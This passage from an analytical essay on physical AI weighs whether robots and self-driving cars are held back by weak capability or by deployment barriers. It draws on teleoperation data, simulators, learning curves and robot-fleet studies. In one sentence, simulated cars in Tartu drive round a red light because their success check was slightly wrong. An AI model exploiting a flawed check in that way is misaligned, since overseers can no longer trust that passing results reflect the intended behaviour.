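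Simulation is less useful for teaching robots to handle objects, so developers pay people to produce training data. In teleoperation, a person repeatedly steers a real robot through a task such as folding a towel, while the system records video from several cameras and the position of every joint. This counts as practice rather than deployment because the task is done only to collect data.

Collecting robot data before deployment has become a business. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data, gathered more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in less than a year. In China, robot training centres employ people to guide machines through household and factory tasks, part of an effort that *Form Before Data*, by the blogger adlrocha, describes as state-scale.

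Filming people is simpler still. The delivery company DoorDash pays its drivers up to $25 an hour to record themselves doing housework, adlrocha reports, and the start-up Micro1 has a thousand people in sixty countries cooking and cleaning with iPhones strapped to their heads. These videos can show far more kitchens than any training centre could build. But a film of someone picking up an egg shows roughly where the fingers went, not how hard they pressed. Teleoperation records the robot's own movements, but it requires a robot and a trained operator. Goldberg calls the first results from models trained on teleoperation data intriguing, and the evidence so far doesn't support a much stronger claim.

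### Waymo's start in 2017

Waymo's history is evidence for this view. In 2017 it put cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, before it had opened a driverless service to the public. By then it had driven about 4 million test miles across 23 US cities. It had also simulated 2.5 billion miles in the previous year, more than 600 times its total road mileage. On a private track, its staff had staged 20,000 different scenarios, including people jumping out of canvas bags and skateboarders lying on their boards.

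The preparation needed before the first driverless mile took four million miles of road testing, which is surprisingly little. Waymo now drives that far in a week or two.

The road miles mattered more than the totals suggest, though. Waymo's virtual cars practised hard cases that real cars had already met, or drove old routes again, so the simulator multiplied real experience and could not have replaced it. After the start, wide driverless service took years longer, although lack of skill may not have been the only reason.

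### Where simulators get their facts

Developers calibrate driving simulators largely against logs from real vehicles, so Waymo's complaint about smoothing over still applies. In the version of Xiaomi's simulator that produced its benchmark results, pedestrians follow the paths they took in the original recording, whatever the simulated car does. Gigaflow's pedestrians do react, but the same network controls them and the cars, so they react in whatever way its training rewarded. Neither simulator can reproduce how the cyclist reacts to an empty car unless someone already knows the reaction and builds it in.

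Randomisation doesn't solve this, because developers can randomise only the factors they have thought of, and the engineers with the green sample boards had not thought to vary colour.

The first problem with simulating manipulation is the physics. When a gripper closes on an object, the result depends on exactly where the edges touch, how far the material gives, and friction that varies with microscopic features of the surface. Engineers find all of these hard to measure and harder to model. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. A robot trained in a simulation that looks perfect can therefore learn movements that fail on real objects.

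Goldberg also estimates how far robots are from having enough real data. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of robot experience and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

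The calculation's estimates of how much data robots need and how fast it can be collected are both uncertain. Scale AI's 100,000 hours amount to more than 11 years of data, and collecting 11 years of data every year would cut the wait to about 9,000 years. A hundred thousand robots working round the clock would finish in one year. A robot also may not need as much data as a chatbot, especially if it starts with a model that has already learned from text and pictures. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, so his estimate is best read as a warning that teleoperating a few hundred machines won't produce them soon.

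Goldberg's remedy is to put robots to work at narrow jobs, which engineers would make them reliable at by combining machine learning with older methods based on geometry and physics. The robots would collect data as they worked and then move on to related jobs. Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, has gathered 22 years' worth of robot data this way in four years, from more than 100 million packages. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he too is recommending the kind of experience he has. Even a large amount of package-sorting data won't teach a robot to fold a shirt. The Robot Report notes that roboticists remain divided over whether they need more data or more engineering.

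The best-known argument against building manipulation skill in simulation therefore leads back to the deployment feedback loop. It also gives some support to the view that capability can be built before deployment, because engineering made Ambi's machines good enough at sorting packages to be worth using in a warehouse before they had any of this data.

### How much data calibration needs

Someone who favours learning before deployment can accept all of this and still question how much real data a simulator needs. Correcting a simulator, or a policy trained in one, may take far less real data than training a policy on recordings alone.

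Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested this on driving habits. In their simplest version of self-play, a car gains a point for reaching its destination and loses one for crashing or leaving the road. The reward includes no points for giving way when people expect it. Cars trained this way were less polite, and sometimes drove through narrow gaps in front of other traffic. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, maintains by contrast that cooperative driving, such as yielding to a merging vehicle, emerges from self-play without help.

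To correct this, the researchers trained a small imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving. They then ran about 60 years of self-play with a penalty for straying from the imitator:

total loss = self-play loss + λD

Here D measures how much the car's choice of actions differs from the imitator's in the situations the car gets into, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The imitator drives poorly on its own, but it only has to pull the self-play policy towards human habits.

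In tests among recorded human traffic, the plain self-play car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding the 30 minutes of human driving lowered that to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a leading imitation system trained on 52 days of driving. However, the car then left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. Training also used more real data than the 30 minutes of driving, since the street layouts and starting positions came from Waymo's much larger public dataset. Because the recorded humans couldn't react to the car, the test measures whether it fits in with what people did, but not how they would have responded to it.

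Moving to a new country may not need much data either. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained on human driving in Boston on simulated streets in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its destination in 42% of scenes. After self-play on Singapore's lane map, with the local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers, its success rate rose above 90%. This result makes Tesla's arrival in China without Chinese data look less surprising.

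Small samples are good for learning common behaviour but nearly useless for learning rare behaviour. If drivers do something odd once in every thousand hours, a given half-hour has about a one in 2,000 chance of including it. A developer can look for such behaviour in years of supervised testing or in other people's dashcam footage, but neither source will contain it if people behave that way only around a car with nobody in it. The reply therefore works for ordinary driving habits but largely fails to answer Waymo's best example, the reaction to an empty car.

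### Which tasks are separable

A task is separable if a developer can build the skill for it without deploying the machine. This requires accurate simulation that takes little compute. A computer must also be able to check success, because reinforcement learning needs millions of grades, too many for people to award by hand. The cars in Tartu drove round the red light because the check was slightly wrong. Finally, most of the variables that matter should be known and measured, since a developer can't simulate one that nobody has measured or thought of.

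| Task | Simulation | Checking success | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on four legs | Cheap, and accurate enough with randomisation | Easy: the robot stays up and goes where it should | Few, and the robot can feel most of them through its joints |
| Driving | Cheap and good for vehicles, doubtful for people's reactions | Easy for crashes, harder for traffic law and courtesy | Other people's intentions |
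| Manipulation | Poor for friction, contact and soft objects | Easy for a dropped package, hard for a neatly folded shirt | Many, including weight, stiffness and surface texture |

Of the three, walking therefore depends least on deployment and manipulation most, with driving in between. This order could change, because a good simulator of friction and soft materials, which automated AI research might help produce, would make manipulation less dependent on deployment.

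Separability also varies a lot within each task. Keeping a car in its lane on an empty road is almost as separable as walking. Picking up identical rigid boxes is far more separable than packing a bag of groceries, where the robot can't tell how ripe the peaches are until it has squeezed one.

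## The view that capability and deployment cannot be told apart

The first two views both assume that when physical AI is late, somebody could in principle find out whether weak machines or outside obstacles were to blame. The third view is that this question often has no answer. What a self-driving car can do today depends on how much earlier versions drove, and how much those versions drove depended on what they could do. In such cases, the delay can't be divided into a share due to weak machines and a share due to outside obstacles.

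Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so it has to be pieced together from work that economists, a geneticist and robot researchers did for other purposes. Some of them would probably reject the conclusion.

### Where the parts come from

Economists have long doubted that inventing a technology and spreading it are separate stages. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, calls the spread of a technology an intrinsic part of innovation, because what users learn feeds back into the design. One of Hall's examples is hybrid corn in the American Midwest, where when planting took off in an area depended on how quickly suppliers had adapted the seed to local conditions. Late areas lacked suitable seed, which is a capability limit, but the reason was that suppliers hadn't yet adapted any for them, which looks more like a deployment limit.

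Hall also reports Rosenberg's point that an old technology often improves when a new one threatens it, as sailing ships did in the nineteenth century. The standard for "well enough" can therefore rise. If human-driven cars get better automatic braking, an unchanged robotaxi that was good enough last year may not be good enough this year.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to the full argument in their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare self-driving with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Narayanan summarizes the lesson on a slide as "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation." Both technologies improved in a loop, but AlphaZero took a few hours and cars took over two decades, because safety limited how much bigger each round of driving could be than the last.

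Even so, they distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption, and argue that each moves at its own pace. Their case for slow economic change is meant to hold however fast the methods improve, so it depends on the three being separable.

Robot researchers have gone furthest in building the loop. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes it as a series of deployments in which each new version of a model trains on data collected at work by a robot running the previous version. Version three therefore depends partly on a deployment that version two made possible. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, write that this kind of learning "recasts deployment from an endpoint of training into a source" of improvement. They describe a way to train robots but make no claim about how to explain delays.

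### Bricks and mortar

The argument's core logic comes from a dispute about genes and upbringing. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, no one can say how much each contributed to a single result. If two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) describes this claim as widely accepted for genes and environment in individual cases.

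An experiment by Wang and colleagues lets us try the division on robots. They trained a policy on stored data, then let 16 two-armed robots practise for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of experience. They did this with two ways to estimate how promising a situation is. The scores below are averages over four long tasks, such as brewing tea and packing shoes, where 1 is perfect.

| | Before fleet practice | After fleet practice |
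|---|---|---|
| Older learning method | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Newer learning method | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The best score is 19 points higher than the worst. If practice is added first and the better method second, practice accounts for 6 of those points, about a third. If the better method is added first, practice accounts for 12, nearly two-thirds. Neither order is the right one, since the best robots had both. Averaging the two results gives practice 9 points, but that is a convention for sharing credit and adds no information about the robots.

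The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on small differences between scores that people assigned by hand. The robots were also doing staged practice rather than real work. But whatever the exact figures, the difficulty arises whenever practice helps more with one method than with another.

One fallback is to explain differences across a population instead of single results. One could compare fifty cities and ask how much of the variation in robotaxi use goes with local law and how much with software quality. Statisticians call this analysis of variance. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which cases are in the sample. If all fifty cities have the same permissive law, the law will account for none of the variation, even though a ban would stop every car.

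Averages can hide an interaction altogether. Wang and colleagues also tried two rival training methods on the fleet, and both averaged 0.85 over the study's eight tasks. But one scored 0.84 at brewing tea and 0.70 at packing shoes, while the other scored 0.60 and 0.90. A company that sold tea-making robots would therefore choose a different method from one that packed shoes.

Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects add up, so that practice adds the same number of points whatever the method, each cause has a definite share.

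### A minimal model

A simple formula makes the argument easier to test:

Q = A × E^b

Q is quality, measured in miles per serious failure. E is cumulative experience in miles, and A is the state of research, meaning how much quality the developer's methods produce from a given amount of experience. The learning exponent b determines how quickly quality grows with experience. At b = 0.5, quality grows with the square root of experience, so four times the miles gives twice the quality. That value is only an illustration, and real values have to be measured.

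Research and experience multiply each other here. For a car with Q = 10,000 and E = 10 million miles, another million miles would raise Q by about 490. If A were ten times higher, the same million miles would raise Q by about 4,900. The economist Richard Nelson argued that dividing up the credit for economic growth makes little sense when inputs make each other more productive in this way, according to *Technology and Growth* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997).

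Now suppose the car won't be widely used until it is a hundred times better, at 1 million miles per serious failure. If research makes no progress, E^0.5 must rise a hundredfold, so E must rise 10,000-fold, to 100 billion miles. If research raises A tenfold, E^0.5 only has to rise tenfold, so E must rise a hundredfold, to 1 billion miles.

| Research multiplies A by | Total experience needed |
|---|---|
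| 1 | 100 billion miles |
| 2 | 25 billion miles |
| 10 | 1 billion miles |
| 50 | 40 million miles |
| 100 | 10 million miles, which the car already has |

One billion miles is nearly four times Waymo's driverless total in mid-2026, and 100 billion is about 370 times that total. A person reading the top row would be right to say the car lacks deployment, and a person reading the bottom row would be right to describe the same shortfall as a lack of research.

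There is a good objection to this. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log Q = log A + b log E

The effects add up on this scale, so Lewontin's exception applies. Once a company has become a hundred times better by raising A tenfold and E a hundredfold, each change has contributed a factor of ten, whichever came first. Under the model, progress already made can therefore be divided cleanly between A and E, but the remaining shortfall cannot, because it could be closed in several ways and nobody has taken any of them yet.

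The split of past progress is also less certain than it looks, because nobody observes A directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how researchers handle the same problem for AI models trained on large amounts of computing power. They count as algorithmic progress any improvement that the extra computing doesn't explain, much as economists infer technical progress from growth that labour and capital don't explain. For cars, the unexplained part would depend on b. If Q and E have both risen a hundredfold, the improvement attributed to research is tenfold if b is 0.5, about 32-fold if b is 0.25, and zero if b is 1.

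Research may depend on experience. Nelson (1994), in *An Agenda for Formal Growth Theory*, notes that what people learn by using a technology often takes effect by changing which problems researchers work on. A team that has never run cars on a freeway at night doesn't know which of the many possible failures to study. If all of the tenfold rise in A came from problems that the fleet had exposed, it would be just as fair to credit the miles with the whole hundredfold gain. Plotting quality against miles would then give a learning exponent of 1 when the true value was 0.5.

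The formula could understate how closely capability and deployment are linked. It treats a tenfold research gain as equally useful to a company with a million miles and one with a billion. Language models don't seem to work like that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that builders of the largest models have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while builders of smaller ones have gained far less. Some improvements look modest at small scale, so a developer can't easily identify them without using a lot of computing power. If driving is similar, a company without a big fleet might discard a training method that would have been excellent with one.

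That comparison is only suggestive, since computing power and road miles are different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because scale was growing. If road miles stayed scarce, researchers might look for methods that needed few of them, as the developers of self-play simulators have.

### Putting a date on the question

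The best reply to all this gives up on shares and asks what would happen if somebody removed the obstacles. Lewontin recommended something similar for genetics. He thought the proper object of study was the "norm of reaction", a table of what each genotype turns into in each environment. A table for the model car, which needs Q = 1 million, might look like this:

| | Barriers stay, E remains 10 million | Barriers go, E reaches 1 billion |
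|---|---|---|
| Research stands still | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Research raises A tenfold | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the table in hand, one can ask two questions that do have answers.

**Question one** is how well the system would perform if its software were frozen and every barrier were lifted today. The model car drives 10,000 miles per serious failure and needs to drive a hundred times as many, so it is limited by capability, regardless of how it got that way.

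**Question two** is whether the car would meet the standard if the barriers were lifted and the system learned for some years. Suppose that takes experience to 1 billion miles while research raises A tenfold. The car now meets the standard. With the barriers in place, the same research would have left it at 100,000. On this question the car is deployment-limited, in the sense that it would have become good enough if people had been free to use it. The two labels don't conflict, because the two questions are about different dates.

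Question two needs an assumption about how much research will progress in the meantime. If research stands still, a billion miles takes the car only to 100,000, and it still fails. Without a shared assumption, two forecasters who agree about the barriers can disagree about the answer because one expects better algorithms. The question also needs a time limit, since a car that needs fifteen years of driving is no use to someone asking about the next five.

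A self-driving car relies on maps, remote staff and depots, and an operator entering a new city may have none of them. Question one lifts every barrier, including cost and supply, so the car gets all three. If it then drives well, their absence was a deployment limit. If it still drives between the cones into a closed lane, the fault is in the software. The tester can specify the car's surroundings and hold them fixed, even though a defender of the thesis can fairly say that the car and its surroundings form one system.

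A regulator deciding whether to license a car this year needs question one. A forecaster, or a government deciding whether to run a pilot scheme, needs question two as well. The regulator can't simply adopt the forecaster's answer, because lifting the barriers for a weak car has a price. The number of serious failures on the way from E₀ to E₁ miles is the sum of 1/Q over every mile driven, which for b = 0.5 comes to

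failures = (2/A) × (√E₁ − √E₀)

If research makes no progress, the model car would have 18,000 serious failures between 10 million and 1 billion miles. If A rose tenfold before the driving began, it would have 1,800. Many barriers exist because of failure counts like these, so capability partly determines the rules that limit deployment. A human ready to take over should stop most of the failures from becoming crashes. This makes supervised use attractive for a weak system, regardless of Waymo's view of the resulting data.

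### Three kinds of delay

The two questions sort delayed systems into cases, and the thesis holds for only one of them.

| System | Software frozen, barriers lifted today | Barriers lifted, then years of learning | Can one tell the limits apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, awaiting a permit | Good enough | Good enough | Yes: deployment-limited |
| Weak, and supervised use would improve it | Not good enough | Good enough | Not without a date |
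| Weak, and use would not improve it | Not good enough | Not good enough | Yes: capability-limited |

A driverless truck could already meet the standard on the roads it would use and lack only a permit. Its skill may come from years of earlier deployment, but that history has no bearing on what is stopping it now, and it could start work as soon as the permit was granted.

It can be hard to know whether the truck is finished. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives an example from medicine of how internal tests can mislead. A tool made by the health-software company Epic to predict sepsis seemed highly accurate in such tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would often mean that the doctor had spotted the problem first. Evidence from the road is also slow to collect. To be 95% confident that a truck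 has less than one serious failure per million miles, a tester needs about 3 million miles without any, assuming the software doesn't change and the risk is constant. California asks makers of heavy trucks for a million test miles. A permit office may therefore be unable to tell a finished truck from a nearly finished one, even though there is a real difference between them.

The thesis is right about a weak system that supervised use would improve. It is correct to call such a system incompetent, and also correct to say that it is incompetent because nobody has let it work. Neither can be singled out as the real reason unless the question specifies a date. The dispute over Waymo in the first half of 2026 was partly of this kind. Its cars were not ready for certain freeway work zones in May, and the company discovered and fixed the problem by driving on freeways.

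A system belongs here only if the experience it needs has to come from use. Wang and colleagues raised their robots' average score on eight tasks from 0.76, for a policy trained only on demonstrations, to 0.95. Fleet practice, all of it staged, supplied the last 7 points of that gain, and offline training supplied the rest. A developer who can buy 60 robot-hours of practice doesn't need a shop to hire the robots first, so barriers to deployment weren't holding these robots back. The more easily a task can be practiced outside deployment, the less often such barriers will delay progress on it. Driving among strangers still has to be learned partly in use, at least for the reactions people show only to an empty car, and so do many handling jobs in places too varied to copy.

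Staged practice can also be expensive. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a day on which 96 robots learned from their own attempts between 10:37 and 18:30. Nobody demonstrated the tasks or corrected the robots, but people had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, watch for danger and reset the scene for the next one. The whole fleet stopped for an hour during these workers' lunch break. If a paying customer would cover some of that labour cost, a ban on service slows learning, even for a task that a developer could in principle stage.

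The remaining systems are weak and would stay weak however much anyone used them. In the formula, b is zero, so Q = A and extra miles don't change Q. One cause is hardware, since a robot hand with no sense of touch won't gain one through use. Another is that the machine can't tell whether it has succeeded. *Physical AI* observes that the loop has worked best where success is easy to detect, because robots can then label their own experience. Grasping is the classic example, since a robot can check whether it is holding something. One system learned from more than 580,000 grasp attempts and could then pick up objects it had never seen with 96% success.

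Systems can leave this group. In the *Learning while Deploying* experiments, one training method scored 0.70 at packing shoes both before and after the fleet practiced, while another method, with the same robots and the same four hours, reached 0.90. Anyone who tested only the first method would have concluded that practice was useless for the task.

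## How much added experience improves performance

The three views differ first on how much a machine gains from more experience. If ten times as much driving made a car ten times as reliable, the company with the biggest fleet would be hard to catch, and a ban on deployment would greatly slow improvement. If it made the car only twice as reliable, developers might do better to put their effort into simulators and training methods. In the model car's formula, Q = A × E^b, the learning exponent b determines the size of this gain. The examples so far have assumed that b is 0.5.

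### Learning curves before AI

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the best-known early estimate in 1936. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, he reported that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law puts this as

L(N) = L(1) × N^(−b)

where L(N) is the labour for the Nth aircraft. A 20% fall per doubling means that b is about 0.32. The eighth aircraft then takes about half as much labour as the first, and the hundredth a little under a quarter.

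A later rule about breakdowns is closer to the problem of self-driving cars. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failures of several machines under development against their running time. The total number of failures grew more slowly than the hours did:

F(T) = K × T^(1−b)

The number of failures in the first T hours is F(T) = K × T^(1 − b), where K is a constant for the machine and b sets how quickly the failure rate falls. The failure rate at time T is the slope of F, (1 − b) × K × T^(−b), so the time between failures grows in proportion to T^b. If K = 1 and b = 0.5, the machine fails 10 times in its first 100 hours and 100 times in its first 10,000. The typical gap between failures grows from 20 hours at hour 100 to 200 hours at hour 10,000.

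This is the model car's formula with hours in place of miles. Reliability engineers commonly expect b to lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Even within that range, the experience needed for a big improvement varies enormously with b.

| Learning exponent b | Gain in reliability from ten times the experience | Experience needed for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 4.6 million times as much |
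| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10,000 times as much |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 2,200 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times as much |

Duane's machines improved because engineers examined the failures and redesigned the parts responsible, so b reflects their work as well as the running time. If they had ignored the failures, b would have been zero.

### Separating experience from research

*The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2014) warns that such curves can overstate the effect of experience. Research and the passage of time also improve products, usually while output is growing, so anyone who plots performance against output alone will credit experience with the whole improvement.

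The model car shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose research improves A at a steady rate h per year while total experience E grows at a steady rate g, both measured in logarithms. Then log Q grows by h + bg per year. Dividing by g gives the slope of the line on the plot:

apparent exponent = b + h/g

If a fleet's experience quadruples every year and research alone doubles reliability every year, the log-log slope of reliability against experience is 0.5, even if the cars learn nothing from their miles. If experience only doubles each year, the same research produces a slope of 1, so the company that expanded more slowly would appear to learn more from its experience.

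Causation can also run from performance to experience. Nordhaus pointed out that people buy more of a product as it gets cheaper, so falling costs also raise output. Similarly, a robotaxi company adds cars when its software improves. Nordhaus was writing about models used to plan energy policy, where an exaggerated exponent makes large early purchases of an immature technology look worthwhile. A forecaster who estimated b from one robotaxi company's history could overestimate the value of early deployment in the same way.

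A better estimate would come from comparing fleets that have different amounts of experience but use the same learning method over the same period. Such a comparison is hard to arrange with a taxi service but possible in a robot laboratory.

### How often a fleet meets something new

It is also possible to work out what the exponent would be if progress depended entirely on meeting rare events. Suppose that events of type i, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, turn up at random an average of r_i times per mile. The chance of driving M miles without meeting one is exp(−r_i M). The rate at which the fleet meets types it has never seen is therefore

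new types per mile = Σ r_i × exp(−r_i M)

Common types add almost nothing to this sum because the fleet has almost certainly seen them already, and very rare types add little because they hardly ever happen. Types with r_i = 1/M add the most. After a million miles, a typical surprise is therefore something that happens about once in a million miles, and after 100 million miles, about once in 100 million.

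How quickly the sum falls depends on how many rare types there are. Suppose they have a power-law tail, meaning that the number of types with a rate above r grows in proportion to r^(−a) as r gets smaller. The index a has to be between 0 and 1, since at 1 or above the rare types taken together would happen infinitely often. The number of types with rates close to r is then proportional to r^(−a−1), and the sum becomes an integral over r from zero upwards:

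∫ r × exp(−rM) × r^(−a−1) dr = ∫ r^(−a) × exp(−rM) dr

Substituting x = rM takes M outside the integral and leaves a constant times M^(−(1−a)). For a = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in miles therefore cuts the rate of new types to a tenth.

| Tail index a | Effect of 100 times the miles on the rate of new types | Miles needed to cut that rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Falls 40-fold | 18 times as many |
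| 0.5 | Falls 10-fold | 100 times as many |
| 0.8 | Falls 2.5-fold | 100,000 times as many |

If a car fails whenever it meets a new type of situation, and its developers fix how it handles each type after the first failure, then miles per failure grow as M^(1−a). The learning exponent b is therefore 1 − a, and the usual range for Duane's rule corresponds to a tail index a between 0.4 and 0.7. This is one possible explanation of why reliability follows a power law, but it doesn't show that Duane's machines worked this way.

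The result holds even if a machine needs several examples of each type. With a = 0.5, a car that needs ten examples of each type will fail about 3.5 times as often as a car that needs one. But that ratio is the same at any mileage, so the exponent is still 0.5.

Other assumptions matter more. The derivation treats the miles as random draws from everything that can happen, but a fleet that keeps to the same streets encounters only what happens there. It also assumes that the list of event types is fixed. If people keep inventing new vehicles and new ways to close a road, the rate at which cars encounter new types of event will level off above zero. But a car that handles most new events correctly the first time will fail much less often than the derivation suggests, and developers can achieve some of that through better training methods, without more driving.

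The list of rare types might also be short. If there were only 1,000, each occurring once in a million miles, an operator would have about a 95% chance of encountering all of them in 10 million miles. Progress would then be faster than any power law. An operator could tell which kind of tail it faces by recording the mileage at which each new type appeared, although it would first have to decide what counts as a new type.

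### Waymo's scaling laws

Waymo has studied how its models improve with more data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model received five seconds of a scene and predicted how eight road users, including the Waymo car, would move over the next 11 seconds. The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving, cut into nearly 60 million clips. Safety drivers did all the driving by hand.

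The researchers set a computing budget and tried different ways of spending it. A small model could train on many examples for the same money as a large model could train on a few. They repeated this for seven budgets and found that, for a budget C, the best choices followed

model size ∝ C^0.63

training examples ∝ C^0.44

Ten times the computing power therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The exponent 0.44 describes how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. It is not a learning exponent, because it doesn't measure how much better the resulting model will be.

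The predictions also improved with computing power, roughly following a power law, but the improvement slowed at the largest budgets. A power law that levelled off at a fixed minimum error fitted the results significantly better than one that continued indefinitely. The minimum may reflect how unpredictable traffic is. It may also come from limits of the experiment, such as overlapping clips or the small set of features the models received about each scene.

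Two of the findings are relevant to how much driving a company needs. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model but trained on much more data. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. They also trained models only on the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the Waymo car. Ten miles of these road users' travel were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. This would make useful data much cheaper, although Waymo's cars had recorded all of those road users, so the observed miles still depended on Waymo's own driving.

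### What prediction error says about driving

These tests measure open-loop error, meaning the model predicts a path but never drives it, so its mistakes cannot build up. A typical measure is the average distance between the path the person took and the closest of the model's 12 predictions.

Baniodeh and colleagues therefore also ran a closed-loop test, in which the models controlled a simulated car for 30 seconds. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others responded to the simulated car. A run failed if the car caused a collision or got much more or much less far along its route than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as the training budget rose, in much the same way as the open-loop error.

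Several earlier studies had found that open-loop scores predicted driving performance poorly. The Waymo team thinks this is because those studies compared models of quite different designs, whereas its own models differed only in scale. If so, open-loop error can show whether more data and computing have improved a particular design, but it may still mislead anyone choosing between two designs. *Physical AI* gives another reason for caution, citing a robot-arm study in which the version of a model with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse at the task than the version with the highest success rate.

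The closed-loop test partly measures resemblance to a human driver, so a car that sensibly waited longer than the person did could fail. The budgets also covered too narrow a range to establish that failures follow a power law. Because all the training data came from human driving, the study can't show whether driverless miles improve a model more than supervised ones. It does show that, even at large amounts, more ordinary human driving still made the models better at controlling a simulated car.

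### Ninety-six robots

The best controlled evidence comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, an October 2026 study of a fleet built by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. The team varied the number of robots and kept practice time per robot the same, which largely avoids Nordhaus's problem. The two-armed robots learned five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, completing a phone-charging routine, assembling a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box.

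Training had three stages. Training on human demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3%. Operators then watched the robots work and took over when one was about to fail, as in DAgger, and training on these corrections raised the average to 81.0%. In the last stage, the robots learned only from their own attempts, and the average rose to 97.3%, well above the roughly 81% that people achieved when operating the robots by remote control.

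The last stage uses failures to choose which successes the policy trains on more often. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of what the robot saw shortly before the end and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches. The policy then trains on those stretches more often. For example, if one robot fails to get the lid onto a phone box, the policy will train more on attempts in which robots got the lid on.

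The 97.3% average uses results from the largest fleet tried for each task: 96 robots for phone packaging, 32 for the stool and 16 for the other three tasks. Phone packaging therefore gives the most information about the effect of fleet size. The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not collected any of the training data.

| Robots practising | Success rate | Failures in 120 trials | Trials per failure |
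|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% | 25 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 | 13 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 | 20 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 | 60 |

These returns diminish when measured by success rate, but not when measured by trials per failure. Going from 16 robots to 32 adds nearly six percentage points of success, and going from 32 to 64 adds only 2.5. But each doubling of the fleet roughly halves the failures, and so roughly doubles the trials per failure. That corresponds to a learning exponent of about 1, well above the usual range for Duane's rule. Phone charging followed the same pattern, with 12 failures after practice by four robots, six with eight robots and three with 16. Trials per failure is the more useful measure for a business that has to send someone to deal with every failure.

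The exponent is very uncertain, though, because the comparison between 16 and 96 robots rests on 16 failures against two. That gap is unlikely to be luck, but by a rough calculation it is compatible with any exponent from about 0.35 to 2. The trials also measure only how well one trained policy performed, not how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training. *Physical AI* makes a similar point about the whole field, where success rates usually come from tens or hundreds of trials, so fitted exponents are imprecise.

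In a single day, 96 robots produced about six times as much experience as 16 did. The design also leaves open whether 16 robots practising for six days would have done as well. They might have done better, since they would have had more time to try out each improved policy.

### When more practice made things worse

Fleets of four and eight robots ended up worse at phone packaging than when they started. The smallest fleet finished below its starting policy on all five tasks, although for flowers and T-shirts the difference was only two or three trials in 120. These declines don't fit the formula Q = A × E^b, in which even a little more experience always improves performance.

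The AgiBot team suggests that small fleets collected too few successes to cover the different ways the robots failed. Another possible reason is that the last stage of training did not reuse the demonstrations and corrections from the earlier stages, so a policy practising with a small fleet learned from only a narrow set of examples and may have lost skills it already had.

The learning method mattered about as much as fleet size. With 16 robots on phone packaging, turning off the search for similar successes lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%, which is below the starting policy's rate. By comparison, halving the fleet to eight robots lowered the rate by 16 points.

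When robots learned from human corrections, their success rates levelled off as fleets grew. On phone packaging, success rose from 32.5% with four robots to 65.0% with eight, but only to 67.5% with 16. Doubling the fleet from four to eight left success unchanged at 59.2% on phone charging and 80.0% on stool assembly, and success on stool assembly then dropped to 63.3% with 16 robots. Only the robots that learned from their own attempts kept improving fairly steadily with fleet size, though the two methods' success rates aren't directly comparable because they began from different policies.

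The team tentatively suggests that people could not properly watch and correct so many robots. More corrections may still have helped, because pooling those from several runs raised phone packaging to 79.2%. If human attention was the bottleneck, it matters who provides it, because a robot company has to hire another supervisor for every few robots it adds, whereas Tesla's customers supervise their own cars.

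### Other robot fleets

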